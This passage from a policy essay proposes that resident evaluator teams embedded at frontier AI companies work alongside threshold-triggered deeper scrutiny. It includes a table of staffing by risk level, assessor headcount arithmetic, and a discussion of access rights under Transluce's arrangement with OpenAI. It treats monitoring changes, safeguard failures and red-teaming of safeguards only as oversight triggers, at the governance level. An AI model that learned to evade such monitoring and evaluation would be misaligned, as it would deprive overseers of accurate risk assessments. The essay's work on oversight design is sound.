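A permanent team and a threshold trigger can work together. Charnock and colleagues propose that serious incidents and material changes should lead to targeted investigations within a continuous assessment. Among the possible triggers they list are major increases in ability, new tools, changes to monitoring or permissions, and evidence that a safeguard has failed. Combined with the Frontier Model Forum's idea that scrutiny should deepen near a threshold, the scheme might look like this:

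| Situation | Who is there | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| No model is near a threshold | A small resident team | Sample agents' activity, follow changes to monitoring and check how the company tests its models |
| A model is approaching a threshold | The team and specialists in the relevant danger | Test the model's abilities with independent methods |
| A model has crossed, or nobody can rule it out | The team and people who attack safeguards | Try to break the safeguards and check each repair |
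| An incident occurs or a safeguard fails | The team and investigators | Find the cause and check that the fix lasts |

The resident team would make the threshold trigger less circular, because outsiders would see internal results as they came in and could question a claim that a model was far from a threshold. The trigger would also let the resident team stay small. If there are 300 full-time assessors, a figure consistent with the estimate by Brundage and colleagues, stationing six at each of seven leading companies would take 42 of them, or 14%. The rest could go wherever a model was close to a threshold.

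A team that stays for years may come to see things as the company does. Rotating its members and having colleagues outside the company review its findings would help. A small team will also lack some necessary expertise. Specialists in misalignment might not recognize a dangerous result in virology, so biologists would still need to look at the evidence occasionally, even when the company sees no reason for concern.

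Charnock and colleagues are the clearest supporters of continuous assessment that includes triggers. Until that is feasible, they would accept periodic reviews with extra visits after important changes. Amodei has committed Anthropic to ongoing access, whereas OpenAI's current projects with Apollo and Transluce have end dates.

The AI Evaluator Forum wants every frontier AI company to embed evaluators as a complement to greater public transparency and wider access for other researchers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also supports embedding, but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators' findings have little influence on decisions.

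Supporters of the combined scheme must still settle who can order deeper scrutiny. Under Transluce's current terms, its staff can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce can appeal to executives and the board committee, and can publish what OpenAI refused. A resident team with only those rights could point out that a model was nearing a threshold, but the developer could keep the specialists away.
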